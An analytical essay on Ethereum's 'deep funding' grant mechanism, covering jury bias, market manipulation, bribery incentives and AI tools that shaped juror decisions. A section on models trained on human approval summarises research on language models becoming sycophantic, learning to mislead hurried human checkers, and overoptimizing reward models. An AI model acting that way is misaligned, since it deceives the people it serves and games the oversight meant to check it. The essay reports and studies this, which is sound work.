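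The jury eventually judges seed weights, but it never judges many of the originality scores and dependency weights. If questions are chosen for judging at random, question tokens keep the expected loss from manipulation the same even though some questions are never judged. But a project that knows its question won't be chosen will get its stake back, so it can inflate the price at no risk. GG24's dependency judgements came almost entirely from maintainers who agreed to talk to Mehta, so a library could safely inflate its weight within a project whose maintainers had refused. Most such grants were tiny, but moving those prices may have cost very little too. Traders using Seer's credits didn't risk their own money either, so a project could ask one of them to buy for it.

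The organisers could remove most of this incentive by paying projects according to the jury's weights where they exist and using the market price only for the rest. Gasquez goes further and asks why organisers who have a connected set of comparisons don't skip the market and base payments directly on those comparisons. At the seed level, where the jury is supposed to weigh everything, the market seems to make the grants easier to manipulate without improving them.

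### Spreading and hiding each vote's effect

Buterin thinks deep funding discourages bribery through what he calls incentive smoothing. Each juror's answer slightly changes many grants through the models, and it is hard to trace which answer changed which grant, so no single project has much reason to bribe a juror.

The effect wasn't very smooth in the trial, where removing one juror's 17 comparisons changed the weights by 34% on average. Spreading influence thinly also makes each juror cheaper to bribe. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) notes that a briber needs only a few people if they hold most of the votes, but that when votes are widely spread, each voter has little to lose by accepting a bribe. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about bribing the miners who maintain some blockchains.

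Adding jurors doesn't automatically make a jury safer from bribery. A single judge who would lose $100 if a false verdict damaged the fund would want a bribe of at least $100 to give one. On a jury of 101, a juror with the same stake and a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote expects to lose only $1 by voting falsely, so a briber could buy the 51 votes needed for little more than $51. Real jurors have consciences, so the price would be higher.

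Hiding a vote's effect protects less against bribery than hiding the vote, because a briber can pay for the answer itself. GG24's operators plan to publish the evaluations, so jurors could prove what they had said. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that secret ballots make large-scale vote buying impractical in ordinary elections, whereas blockchain votes allow untraceable bribes with guaranteed payment. Publishing answers without names wouldn't be enough, because a juror who can enter any multiplier up to 1024 and write an explanation can mark her answer with an agreed number or phrase. Publishing only totals would prevent this, but outsiders could no longer check which answers the committee had rejected.

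### AI judges

Some companies would rather have AI than people give the first verdict. In the a16z crypto essay, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes choosing a language model and its prompt before trading starts and recording both on a blockchain. Traders could inspect them in advance, and the model would hold no tokens and could not be bribed. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes and that attackers may plant stories in its sources. Attackers could also test drafts of a false article on the same model until one worked. The firm that published the essay invests in blockchain companies, and Hall works with its research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects.

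Gensyn, a company developing an AI oracle, would keep the token vote as an appeal but require a large majority to overturn the model's answer. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, Gensyn's formula sets the threshold at 95%, so an attacker would need 95% of the votes to overturn a correct answer. But when the model is wrong, anyone with a little over 5% of the votes could stop the other voters from correcting it, and individual UMA holders have had far more than that.

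Gensyn's calculation assumes that the model's answer can be factually right or wrong, and the company leaves subjective questions open. Nobody can calculate a model's error rate on a question like how much credit a library deserves. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests letting models settle clear cases and sending ambiguous ones to people, but in deep funding that would mean sending people almost every question.

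## When models predict the jurors and not the value

A jury that nobody has bribed can still be wrong, and a model builder then earns the prize by being wrong in the same way. The designers' own formulas allow for this. Yeung and colleagues write the jury's expected answer as a project's true weight plus the jurors' expected bias, and note that nobody can measure the true weight in practice. For a single answer, the relation is

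jury's answer = true value + shared bias + individual noise.

Shared bias is the error common to the whole pool of possible jurors, such as overrating famous projects. Individual noise comes from the particular people on a jury. It includes quirks that someone who knows them could predict, as well as unpredictable slips. The organisers pay models for matching the left-hand side of the equation, including any bias and noise in it.

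### Hiding the jurors

To address this, Yeung and colleagues propose hiding the jurors' names so that traders bid what they think a project is truly worth. The price would then be more accurate than the jury, and they call the market a "denoisifier".

Suppose a library deserves 4% of the credit, but few Ethereum developers have heard of it and the juror pool would give it 2.5% on average. Two of the five jurors happen to have built software on it, which raises this jury's expected answer to 3.5%. A trader who knows the five jurors bids 3.5%, one who knows only the pool bids 2.5%, and neither has a reason to bid 4%.

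Hiding the names makes the price worse in this case, because the two friendly jurors partly offset the pool's bias, but it makes prices better over many juries. The table assumes a shared bias of 1.5 percentage points, quirks and slips each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and traders who know everything the organisers don't hide.

| What sets the weight | Errors that remain | Typical error |
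|---|---|---|
| The jury's answer | Shared bias, quirks and slips | 2.1 points |
| The price, if traders know the jurors | Shared bias and quirks | 1.8 points |
| The price, if traders know only the pool | Shared bias | 1.5 points |

So the designers are right about quirks and slips, but their argument holds for the shared bias only if traders have no idea what it is. That is most likely in the first round of a new fund. After that, traders can study earlier verdicts. GG24's organisers published 171 comparisons as well as the jury's weights for 50 repositories. One contestant, Ash, recovered those weights almost exactly from the comparisons without needing any juror's name, according to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

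Publishing less would not solve the problem. Builders need verdicts to learn what the jury knows, and every verdict already has the jurors' shared bias added to the true value.

Traders may also share the jury pool's bias without realising it. Many belong to the same community as the jurors, and language models were trained on that community's writing. The nine language models that Gasquez used in 2025 matched the jurors well, although he had asked them only to compare projects by "their contribution to the Ethereum ecosystem", not to imitate the jurors. The score would be the same whether the models' and jurors' answers reflected the projects' true value or just their reputations.

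### What contestants learned about the jurors

A model that learns the jurors' reasons should also do well on projects they never considered. But it can win the same prize by learning only their habits, which it would then apply to the rest of the list.

The contestant collinsaondongu started from a nearly flat list and kept improving his score by moving weight towards the top. He mainly learned how unequal the weights should be, which isn't information about any particular project. The inequality partly reflects the size of the multipliers that jurors type. Suppose jurors think three projects are worth 4, 2 and 1, which gives them 57%, 29% and 14% of the money. If the same jurors exaggerate by squaring each ratio, the shares become 76%, 19% and 5%. A builder who matches the exaggeration wins, and the top project gains 19 percentage points because of how jurors use numbers.

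Sharpening can also go too far. Achankun started from the trial's data, which were already unequal, and varied a setting for the strength of his own adjustments. His error fell to 0.2993 at a setting of 2.6 but rose to 0.3495 at 4. He concluded that the jury's preferences were moderate. The two contestants started from different lists and reported scores on different scales, but both tuned the spread of the weights without learning why any project deserved its share.

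The contestant i-anasop concluded that centrality in the dependency graph measures the opposite of importance. That overstates a correlation of −0.13 across 50 repositories, but jurors had good reason to ignore centrality, because the network can't run without its clients and specifications, even if few programs import them.

The jurors may also have favoured clients because their names are well known. But popularity alone doesn't explain the verdicts. Counting stars on GitHub led i-anasop's model to overrate web3j, a popular library, and underrate the consensus specifications.

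Jurors rated the cryptography library blst only moderately, although by i-anasop's count 26 projects in the graph depend on it. They could argue that a library also receives credit through the projects that use it, but in prysm, one of those projects, that credit was tiny. Ash, who had the jury's weights at hand, wrote a prompt that puts blst at about 0.4% of prysm's dependency credit, and explained in it that investors already fund the company behind the library (*Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*). If that was the jury's reason, jurors were judging who needs money, although the organisers had asked who deserves credit.

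Another contestant, bobs, built a strategy on this idea. He noticed that TypeScript, Microsoft's programming language, had no weight in hardhat, which uses it, and inferred that the jury saw no need to fund Microsoft. But the jurors' app had about 160 fewer dependency pairs than the contest, so a missing weight may only mean that jurors were never asked about that pair. At the seed level, by contrast, Ash found that signals of funding need were unreliable or negatively related to jury weight, while maturity, adoption and difficulty of replacement predicted it well. The jury may therefore be rewarding different things under the same name at the two levels of the graph.

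### Learning from an earlier jury

One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* ranked all 98 repositories from general knowledge, then compared the ranking with what the entrant called trial jury data. The entrant had ranked mev-boost 49th, but it was 16th in the data. Mev-boost lets validators, the computers that propose blocks of transactions, get ready-made blocks from specialists. The entrant found that over 90% of validators use it, raised its weight and made similar corrections elsewhere. The average gap between the two rankings fell from 11.1 places to 7.2.

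Here the entrant learned something true about Ethereum from the comparison. But the entrant could have picked up a prejudice just as easily, because they looked for a justification only after seeing the answer. The data also ranked Fe, an experimental language, 72nd, although the trial covered only 45 repositories, so some of what the entrant took for the jury's taste probably came from another source, such as a model's predictions.

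Ash's work on dependencies shows both reasons and habits behind jurors' ratings. His earlier model gave go-bip39, a library for handling recovery phrases, 7% of prysm's dependency credit because it looked like an important piece of cryptography. The jury gave it 0.02%. Ash says this is because prysm uses the library once, when someone first sets up a key. A jury should contribute this kind of knowledge about how a dependency is used.

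Ash also noticed that jurors think in tiers. The next dependency after the three-way tie at 20% in prysm received 10%, and two in hardhat received 11% each. The three leaders in prysm may be equally important, or a juror may have entered the same round number for all of them. Either way, the habit matters little, and far less than exaggerated multipliers between seed repositories. If prysm had $1,400 to pass on, moving one dependency from 20% to 23% would change its payment by $42.

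Some signals fit both explanations. In the dependency contest, the most useful signal i-anasop added to the starting weights was whether a project and its dependency shared developers. Shared developers may indicate that the two pieces of software fit closely together, or that maintainers favour people they know. Ash found that jurors gave little to packages from their own organisation, which counts against simple favouritism, but this evidence comes from only two projects.

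### Imitating the jurors directly

The most literal way to predict a jury is to simulate its members. Niemerg entered the 2025 trial with one AI persona per juror. He later tried simulating the ten most active jurors and called the results "lackluster" in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer with round multipliers such as 5. Gasquez had found that the real jurors, as a group, had almost no preference for the first option, so at least that preference came from the language model.

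A jury simulated by language models can also keep some human biases and add its own. In the criminal cases in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models were more consistent than people but returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. Both were biased against White defendants. The models also thought guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, while the timing hardly affected people's judgments.

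Other contestants tried to make their lists robust to different juries. Limonada added random variation to the fitted scores, recalculated the weights many times and looked for rankings that stayed the same. This is a sensible test for noise in individual jurors' judgments, but it can't detect a bias the jurors share, because every simulated jury starts from the same biased scores.

Ash came closest to recovering the jurors' reasons by reading their written explanations. These mentioned market share, maturity, how easily a project could be replaced and whether Ethereum depends on it directly. Builders can check most of those claims and apply the same considerations to projects nobody has judged. Ash regretted not studying the explanations earlier.

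### Is there a truth beyond the jury?

The reviewers of the 2025 write-ups disagreed about what the contest was for. One criticised an entrant for trying to "do better" than the jurors when the purpose was to mimic them and extend their decisions to more projects. Another thought Niemerg's personas could have produced the best model but called them "gaming the system", because the goal was to calculate the projects' weights (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*), although the personas fit the first reviewer's description of the task.

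The argument for predicting the jury is that there may be nothing else to predict. If the community accepts the jury as its judge, what the losing side calls "bias" may only be the jury's values. *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, an appeal for model builders, treats prediction as the whole purpose and argues that only models that accurately predict the operators' decisions should gain any power. After copying the published weights, Achankun likewise concluded that "the best model is the jury itself".

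This argument is convincing for values but not for mistakes. A juror might rank mev-boost low, then move it up after learning that nine in ten validators use it. She would call her first answer a mistake by her own standards, so no outside measure of importance is needed. Another juror might put reliability ahead of attracting developers, and still do so after a week of reading the opposing arguments. Using a model to "correct" his answer would mean overruling his values.

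True value could therefore mean the answer jurors would give after learning the facts they consider relevant and having time to think. Shared bias would then be the part of the pool's first answer that this process would remove. But the final answer may depend on who presents the facts, and well-informed people will still disagree. The jurors must also agree on the question. A team in the 2025 trial argued that if the aim is to help Ethereum progress, funding should depend on expected future contributions, so an ageing project with many competitors should receive less than its history suggests.

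There is little evidence on how far deep funding's jurors would change their minds if they had more time and information. The response times in *deepfunding jury analysis* don't show what jurors knew. Organisers could test this directly by asking jurors to revisit pairs they had already compared, with an hour and a brief from each side for each pair. If the average shift towards the less famous project were half the standard deviation of the shifts, a test of about 31 pairs would usually detect it. With three jurors per pair, each paid $100 an hour, the test would cost $9,300, slightly less than the $10,000 that GG24's organisers promised for write-ups.

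### Models trained on human approval

The best evidence that training on people's judgements also teaches their mistakes comes from language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Part of the explanation is that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

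Short judging times make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers. Training on human approval made the model no more accurate, but people approved its wrong answers more often. GG24's operators allowed 2 to 20 minutes per question.

Too much training against a stand-in can also undo its benefits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its scores. As they optimized answers to score higher with a small model, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell.

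Deep funding is safer in two respects. In the basic loop, jurors answer without seeing the submissions, so the submissions can't sway them. And on the questions jurors judge, a submission that matched their answers perfectly would repeat their errors but not enlarge them. On unjudged questions, however, a model that has learned to reward fame may reward it more than any juror would. If recognition predicts grants, maintainers also have a reason to spend time on publicity instead of the software.

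### Changing what earns the prize

Replacing the jurors each round averages out their quirks over time and makes it less profitable to imitate particular people, but it doesn't remove the shared bias if the new jurors come from the same pool. Organisers could instead draw each jury from one of several pools and reveal which one only after trading ends. If client developers would overrate a project by 3 points and application developers would underrate it by 1, traders who consider both pools equally likely would bid 1 point too much. The remaining error depends on which pools the organisers include.

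Longer deliberation on fewer questions could reduce the shared bias. Suppose one model predicts the true value and a rival predicts the true value plus that bias. The rival wins when verdicts are quick, and judging more questions makes that result more certain. The accurate model starts to win once deliberation removes more than half of the bias, because the verdicts are then closer to its answers than to the rival's. The table uses the usual standard for telling two models apart and assumes that individual noise is as large as the original bias.

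| Share of the bias that deliberation removes | Questions needed to show that the accurate model is better |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No number is enough |
| 60% | 785 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 100% | 31 |

Deliberation would probably reduce noise as well, which would lower these figures. Even so, a jury that thinks slightly longer may cost more and still choose the same winner. If the main problem is shared bias, spending several hours on each of 100 questions makes more sense than a few minutes on each of 1,000.

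Later events can supply part of the missing outside check. When a project drops a library, organisers can record how long the replacement took and compare this with how hard jurors had said it would be. They could use the errors to correct later starting weights, as the organisers of replication markets could after finding their forecasters too optimistic. But organisers need to choose outcomes carefully. A project may survive because it received a grant, and its number of users partly measures the same fame that misled the jury.

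Organisers could also score reasons. Each builder would submit a few factual claims about a project along with its weight, and reviewers would check the claims before learning which weight they supported. This would favour a model that gave go-bip39 a small weight because it runs only at setup over one that guessed a small weight. Paying for arguments that change jurors' minds is riskier because it rewards persuasion. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how easily a model can persuade people who have only a few minutes to check. An opposing builder with money at stake would have a reason to find the false claims.

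## AI assistance to the jury and who really decides

A model's answers can match a jury's because the model predicts the jurors well, or because AI has influenced the jurors. In GG24, the organisers used AI to choose most of the new repositories, set opening prices, and give the jurors project descriptions and suggested answers. Agreement between jurors and models is therefore weaker evidence of good prediction in GG24 than it was in the trial, where the jurors' app offered no AI help.

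| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing new repositories | Picked 80 of 201 candidates | Proposed the 201 and removed 27 of the 80 |
| Opening the market | Set prices for seed repositories and dependencies | Had placed $1,500 in trades by the status report |
| Comparing seed repositories | Wrote summaries and suggested a winner and a multiplier | Made about 200 comparisons |
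| Weighing dependencies | Filled in a weight for each one | Corrected perhaps 4 to 7 per repository |

### Before any juror answered

The 201 candidates came from an open call and from experts the operators consulted. The model that won the trial picked its top 80. The operators then removed those that described themselves as apps or had no code changes in the last three months, which left 53, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

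The model ranked the candidates before anyone applied the eligibility rules, so 27 of the 80 repositories it selected were ineligible. If the 121 it rejected broke the rules at the same rate, about 80 of them were eligible, but jurors could not give them anything. The operators could have applied the rules first and let the model choose from the eligible repositories.

A human jury had selected this model, so people had some indirect influence on the shortlist. But the trial's jurors had compared 45 repositories from three established groups of developers, so their judgments are weak evidence of how well the model ranks 201 candidates from elsewhere. The operators could have tested the ranking by asking jurors to compare ten randomly chosen rejected repositories with the lowest-ranked ones that made the shortlist.

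The same model set the opening prices for the seed repositories, and a system built by Allan Niemerg set them for the dependencies. Niemerg explains in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that good opening prices reduce the losses of whoever supplies liquidity and give reasonable results even if few people trade. Where nobody trades, the AI's estimate determines the grant. The first trader to correct a price takes most of the profit, and Gasquez writes in his notes on deep funding that entering the market early may therefore matter more than having a good model, which could keep good modellers away.

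### What the jurors saw

Verdict, the jurors' app in GG24, sorted the list of 98 repositories by estimated value before asking jurors to choose their top three. One juror noticed that the repositories at the top got more attention, as Niemerg had intended. But jurors who look mainly at the top of an AI's list are less likely to find a project that the AI has wrongly put near the bottom.

The app also showed an AI-written summary of each project. Niemerg based the summaries on a ranking that Gasquez had made from language models' comparisons, using his own software, Arbitron. Gasquez describes Arbitron in *Ranking with Agents*. Niemerg used the version of the ranking calculated with Elo, a rating method from chess.

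When Niemerg asked a language model to describe a repository, it produced promotional text that made every project sound important. So he also gave the model each project's Elo rank, its documentation, a research report and four sample summaries of projects at different ranks. The new summaries were more factual, with details such as a client's share of the network, but their wording also reflected the ranking. If the ranking underrated a project, its summary probably sounded modest too, which would make the mistake harder for a juror to notice.

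Beside each pair, the app showed a suggested winner, a multiplier and a short explanation from a model called Nalla-1. Niemerg calculated an answer from the Elo scores, told the language model to disagree with it less than 10% of the time, and had the model write its reasons. The model was therefore usually justifying an answer it had been given, so a convincing explanation gave jurors little evidence that the ranking was right.

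Niemerg tied the suggestions to one ranking because this made them consistent with each other and reduced the biases he had seen in his simulated jurors. He meant the suggestions as informed opinions that jurors could accept or reject. He also invited other model builders to contribute models, but none had done so by the time he wrote, so every juror saw the same opinion.

### The dependency table

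AI had even more influence on the dependencies. Niemerg started with 13,099 pairs of a repository and a possible dependency. A language model searched the code and removed the pairs in which the repository didn't use the dependency directly. He reports that it removed about 79% and left 5,314, but 5,314 is 41% of the original list, so these figures conflict. Either way, the model removed thousands of pairs before a maintainer saw the list, and running it cost $10–15.

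The system then examined how each repository used its remaining dependencies and compared about five random pairs for every dependency. For each pair, the model argued for one side, argued for the other, and chose a winner and a multiplier. It considered five things:

- how much of the repository's functionality relies on the dependency
- what would break without it
- how hard it would be to replace
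- how much work it saved the developers
- how much of the task it handles, compared with the repository's own code.

These are sensible criteria, but they came from Niemerg's brainstorming, so one designer's idea of value shaped every starting weight. The AI also made many more judgements than people did. The public file of starting weights has 3,517 entries, which implies more than 17,000 AI comparisons, while people had supplied 240 dependency judgements by the time of the status report.

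Maintainers saw the AI's weights in a table and changed the ones they disagreed with. Several said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. One argued that the dependencies ranked second and fourth deserved much more weight because of upcoming protocol work that the AI had no information about.

The share of weight that a maintainer's corrections move is more informative than the number of corrections, because credit is concentrated in a few entries. Three dependencies receive 96% of the credit in checkpointz and 60% in prysm. Four to seven corrections in a table of up to 70 entries can therefore redo most of the allocation if they include the top entries, but hardly affect it if they are all at the bottom.

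Two contestants' scores in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* give a rough idea of that share. One contestant, i-anasop, found that the AI's starting weights differed from the jury's by 1.037 on the three repositories with published answers. If that is the total for all three, the jury placed about 17% of the weight in each repository differently from the AI. If it is the average, the figure is about 52%. Another contestant, James, adjusted the same starting weights using signals such as popularity and led the public leaderboard with 0.164 before the organisers published the answers. According to Ash, the leaderboard averaged the three repositories, so James's list misplaced only about 8% of the weight, which makes 17% the more likely figure for the starting weights.

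A small difference between the AI's weights and the jury's can mean that the AI was accurate or that maintainers left its numbers unchanged. For example, Ash credited the jury with knowing that prysm uses the library go-bip39 only at setup. But Niemerg's system also had a category for dependencies that a repository uses in just one place, so the library's weight of 0.02% may be either a maintainer's judgement or the AI's unchanged estimate. Comparing each of the jury's weights with the public starting file would help to distinguish the two.

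### Rewarding models for matching a model

Contestants could see that the AI's table might influence the result. One of them, i-anasop, expected most jurors to edit only a few values, so treated the starting weights as the "strongest prior", the best available guess before looking at other evidence.

Another entrant used XGBoost, software that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. A dependency's rank in the AI's table accounted for 60% of the model's gain, a measure of how much each input helps reduce the trees' error. That rank and two other measures from the same table together accounted for 77%. The entrant concluded that the model was mainly adjusting the AI's ranking, and that an independently developed baseline might have given quite different results.

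The entrant's model started from the AI's weights and predicted only the gap between them and the jury's, so the 60% doesn't mean that the jury agreed with the AI 60% of the time. If maintainers mainly changed the top few entries, rank would predict their changes well. The figure is therefore compatible with substantial human corrections.

At the dependency level, the circle works like this:

1. An AI system estimates the weights.
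2. The organisers use them as the market's opening prices and put them in the maintainers' table.
3. Maintainers correct some entries and leave the rest.
4. The resulting answers settle the bets and score the models.
5. Traders and builders who stayed close to the AI's weights do well wherever maintainers left them alone.

Niemerg observed that the model and the jurors' tool "ended up reinforcing each other" and presented this as a benefit, since one set of weights served both purposes. This reinforcement also means that an error can persist even after a trader notices it. Suppose the AI gives a library 5%, but its maintainer would say 20% after thinking about it. If there is a 30% chance that the maintainer corrects the entry, the expected verdict is only 9.5%. A trader who knows that the library deserves 20% should still stop buying at 9.5%, because paying more would lose money on average.

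The process is less circular at the seed level because jurors entered their own answers, but the app's suggestions can still affect which model wins. Suppose a juror would have said that A is worth eight times B, the app suggests two, and she settles on four. Under the trial's scoring, models that predict eight and two get the same penalty. If she moves any closer to the suggestion, a model that copies the app beats one that correctly predicted her original opinion.

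Builders could copy the app fairly closely because Gasquez had published his rankings. The XGBoost entrant used them as inputs. Gasquez also entered the GG24 contest himself. There is no sign that he sought an advantage, but organisers could avoid this conflict of interest by keeping any model that advises the jury out of the contest.

A shared suggestion also makes jurors look more consistent. In *deepfunding jury analysis*, two jurors who compared the same core projects agreed 63% of the time. If half of the jurors started following the suggestion, and the rest answered as before and agreed with it 63% of the time, agreement between jurors would rise to 72% without any of them knowing more about the software.

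### What jurors say about the help

Jurors praised the AI summaries more than any other feature, and one called them "the BEST part of the app". Jurors felt more confident, and several compared projects they might otherwise have skipped. This is good evidence that the summaries were useful, but not that the jurors remained independent.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. People are poor at noticing such effects in themselves. Chao, Robertson and Yokum, who study jury decisions, write that even after seeing the experimental data, many people deny that irrelevant numbers or default checkboxes affected them. In a related experiment, Yokum, Robertson and a colleague had about 1,000 mock jurors decide the same medical malpractice case, and concluded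 that jurors could not diagnose their own bias.

This experiment did not involve AI, and a well-founded suggestion is more useful than an irrelevant number, so moving towards a better-informed opinion is often reasonable. But the experiment is a reason not to rely on jurors' own accounts of whether Nalla-1 influenced them. GG24 jurors were also unpaid and had ten comparisons each to make, which made it easy to accept a suggestion. The committee that reviewed the answers wanted strong explanations, and the app supplied one with every suggestion.

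### The case for helping the jury

Jurors without AI help are also subject to influence. Nobody knows all 98 repositories well, and a juror who has never heard of a project may judge it by its fame. A summary of the project's users and role could reduce that bias. Without a prefilled table, there would probably have been almost no data on dependencies, because the earlier app's pairwise comparisons had largely failed at this level.

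There is also evidence that jurors departed from the models' predictions. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Ash reports that copying the seed market's prices gave an error of 0.388. Under the contest's scoring rule, this means about 19% of the money for the scored repositories would go to different projects than under the jury's weights. Ash also tested Claude's estimates on repositories with known jury weights. With an early prompt, the estimates were far off for Solidity and Prysm. With an improved prompt, they were still wrong for Vyper, a programming language, and Aderyn, a security tool, both of which the jury's comparisons placed far above Ash's earlier estimates.

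Another entrant, wizofoz09, interpreted similar surprises differently. He thought the comparisons gave Vyper and the code library Viem "implausibly large" weights because there was so little data, and he reduced their influence. The 171 published comparisons covered 59 repositories, so each repository appeared in about six on average. A few unusual answers could have produced the surprise, and some of the 19% may reflect jurors' large multipliers more than a different view of the projects. Nalla-1's suggestions for those pairs would help show whether the jurors overruled it.

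The contest also gives some support to the claim that a few hundred judgements can steer many models. After the organisers published the 171 comparisons, Ash abandoned months of work based on language models and used the jurors' answers to set the relative weights of 59 of the 98 repositories. These 59 received 79% of the total weight in Ash's preferred submission. Ash reviewed the other 39 by hand, following the reasons that jurors had given.

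That is a strong human influence on one submission, but market prices determine the grants. The jury affects those prices only if builders or other traders trade enough money based on what they have learned.

### Measuring the human part

Gasquez notes that deep funding has no process for checking the final weights and needs claims that evidence could disprove. Organisers have several ways to test the claim that humans steer the result.

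| Test | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Leave the jurors' answers out of a model | Gasquez tried this in the trial, and adding them back did not improve his leaderboard score |
| Leave out one juror at a time | Gasquez did this too, and the most influential juror changed the weights by 34% on average |
| Remove or reverse all the answers and recalculate the grants | None in the organisers' reports on GG24 |
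| Count how often jurors overrule the AI | No rate in Niemerg's account |
| Compare blind answers with assisted ones | No such comparison in Niemerg's account |

The two trial results Gasquez reports in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* are compatible because they measure different things. Leaving out one juror tests how stable the jury's own list is, while leaving out all of them tests whether their answers improve a model. A jury's list can therefore be unstable even if the jury has little influence on which models do well.

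Deleting every evaluation just before GG24 ends would directly change almost none of the grants, except where Gitcoin lets an evaluator's judgement replace a price, because the evaluations determine only the traders' profits and losses. The jury influences the grants mainly at an earlier stage, when traders try to predict its answers. Organisers could measure this influence by comparing the opening and closing prices with the jury's weights. If the opening prices differ from the weights by 0.40 and the closing prices by 0.30, trading has closed a quarter of the gap.

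Contest organisers can test how much the jury could change the result by reversing each of the jury's answers, so that "A is worth four times B" becomes "B is worth four times A", and checking which submission would then win. If the new winner sends 95% of the money to the same places as the real one, the jury controlled at most about 5% of the money in that test. The organisers could run the test on the trial's 30 submissions without asking jurors for anything new. A large change in where the money goes would show only that the jury had room to choose, since a random set of answers might also change the winner.

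**Counting overrides.** If the organisers have kept the suggestions, they can calculate how often jurors chose the other project or changed the multiplier. A low rate is hard to interpret alone, because the AI may be right. Jurors in the trial saw no suggestions, so their comparisons provide a rough baseline. If jurors disagreed with Gasquez's ranking 35% of the time in the trial and 20% in GG24, the fall may be due to the suggestions or to the different jurors and repositories.

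A fairer test would hide Nalla-1's suggestion for a random half of the comparisons. To detect a fall in disagreement from 35% to 20%, the organisers would need about 135 comparisons in each half, or somewhat more because each juror makes several. GG24's 200 seed comparisons were too few, but the trial's 650 would have been enough. The organisers should also test summaries written without the Elo rank, because otherwise jurors who don't see the suggestion would still receive part of the AI's opinion.

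An even simpler option for regular use is for jurors to read the facts, enter an answer, see the AI's suggestion and then decide whether to change their answer. The organisers would score the models against the first answers and use any changes to measure how strongly the AI influenced each juror. A juror who had misread the question could still correct the mistake if the organisers asked for a reason and checked it.

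For the dependency tables, organisers could plant a few known errors, such as swapping the weights of an important library and a minor one. If maintainers catch six of ten planted errors and also correct six real ones, they probably missed about four real errors. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may be optimistic. The organisers would have to warn maintainers that the tables may contain planted errors, and remove any that remained before settling bets.

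### A personal agent for each voter

In February 2026, Buterin called "AI becomes the government" a dystopian goal, in a post quoted by Traders Union. He expected low-quality results while AI is weak and disaster once it is strong. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in the same week he criticised a developer's work on an AI agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI. Deep funding, which he wasn't discussing, also has a long feedback distance. A GG24 evaluator has to wait until the next grant round ends to see how the money was divided, and even then can't easily tell what effect one answer had.

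His alternative was to give each voter a private language model trained on that person's writing and stated values. The model would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to the voter. He preferred this to ordinary delegation, in which people lose their influence once they hand their vote to someone else. He also suggested AI tools that summarise public debates and find points of agreement, and markets that reward good proposals and arguments.

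On a deep funding jury, personal agents would give each juror a separate suggestion instead of one shared by all. A juror's agent could compare all 4,753 pairs of GG24's seed repositories, and the agents of people with different values should give different answers. This would prevent one ranking from influencing everyone only to the extent that the agents' answers differ, and they may not differ much if most of the agents run on the same few language models.

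BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that an agent only interprets a person's values, whereas a voter expresses them directly. BeTrueCore is promoting its own, still unbuilt, voting system, but the objection is reasonable. Many of GG24's maintainers worked out their opinions only in conversation, and an agent trained on their earlier writing couldn't reliably report opinions they hadn't yet formed. Buterin has some sympathy for this concern. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation from May 2026, Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and the value of continuing to think for oneself.

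Another problem with letting the agent decide what to refer to its owner is that it won't refer questions on which it is confident but wrong. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 votes and gets 50 of them wrong by its owner's standards. It refers 40 votes, including ten of the wrong ones, so the other 40 mistakes take effect without her seeing them. If she also answers a random 50 of the remaining 960 questions without first seeing how the agent voted, she can expect to find about two of those mistakes, enough to suggest that the agent makes errors but not to find most of them.
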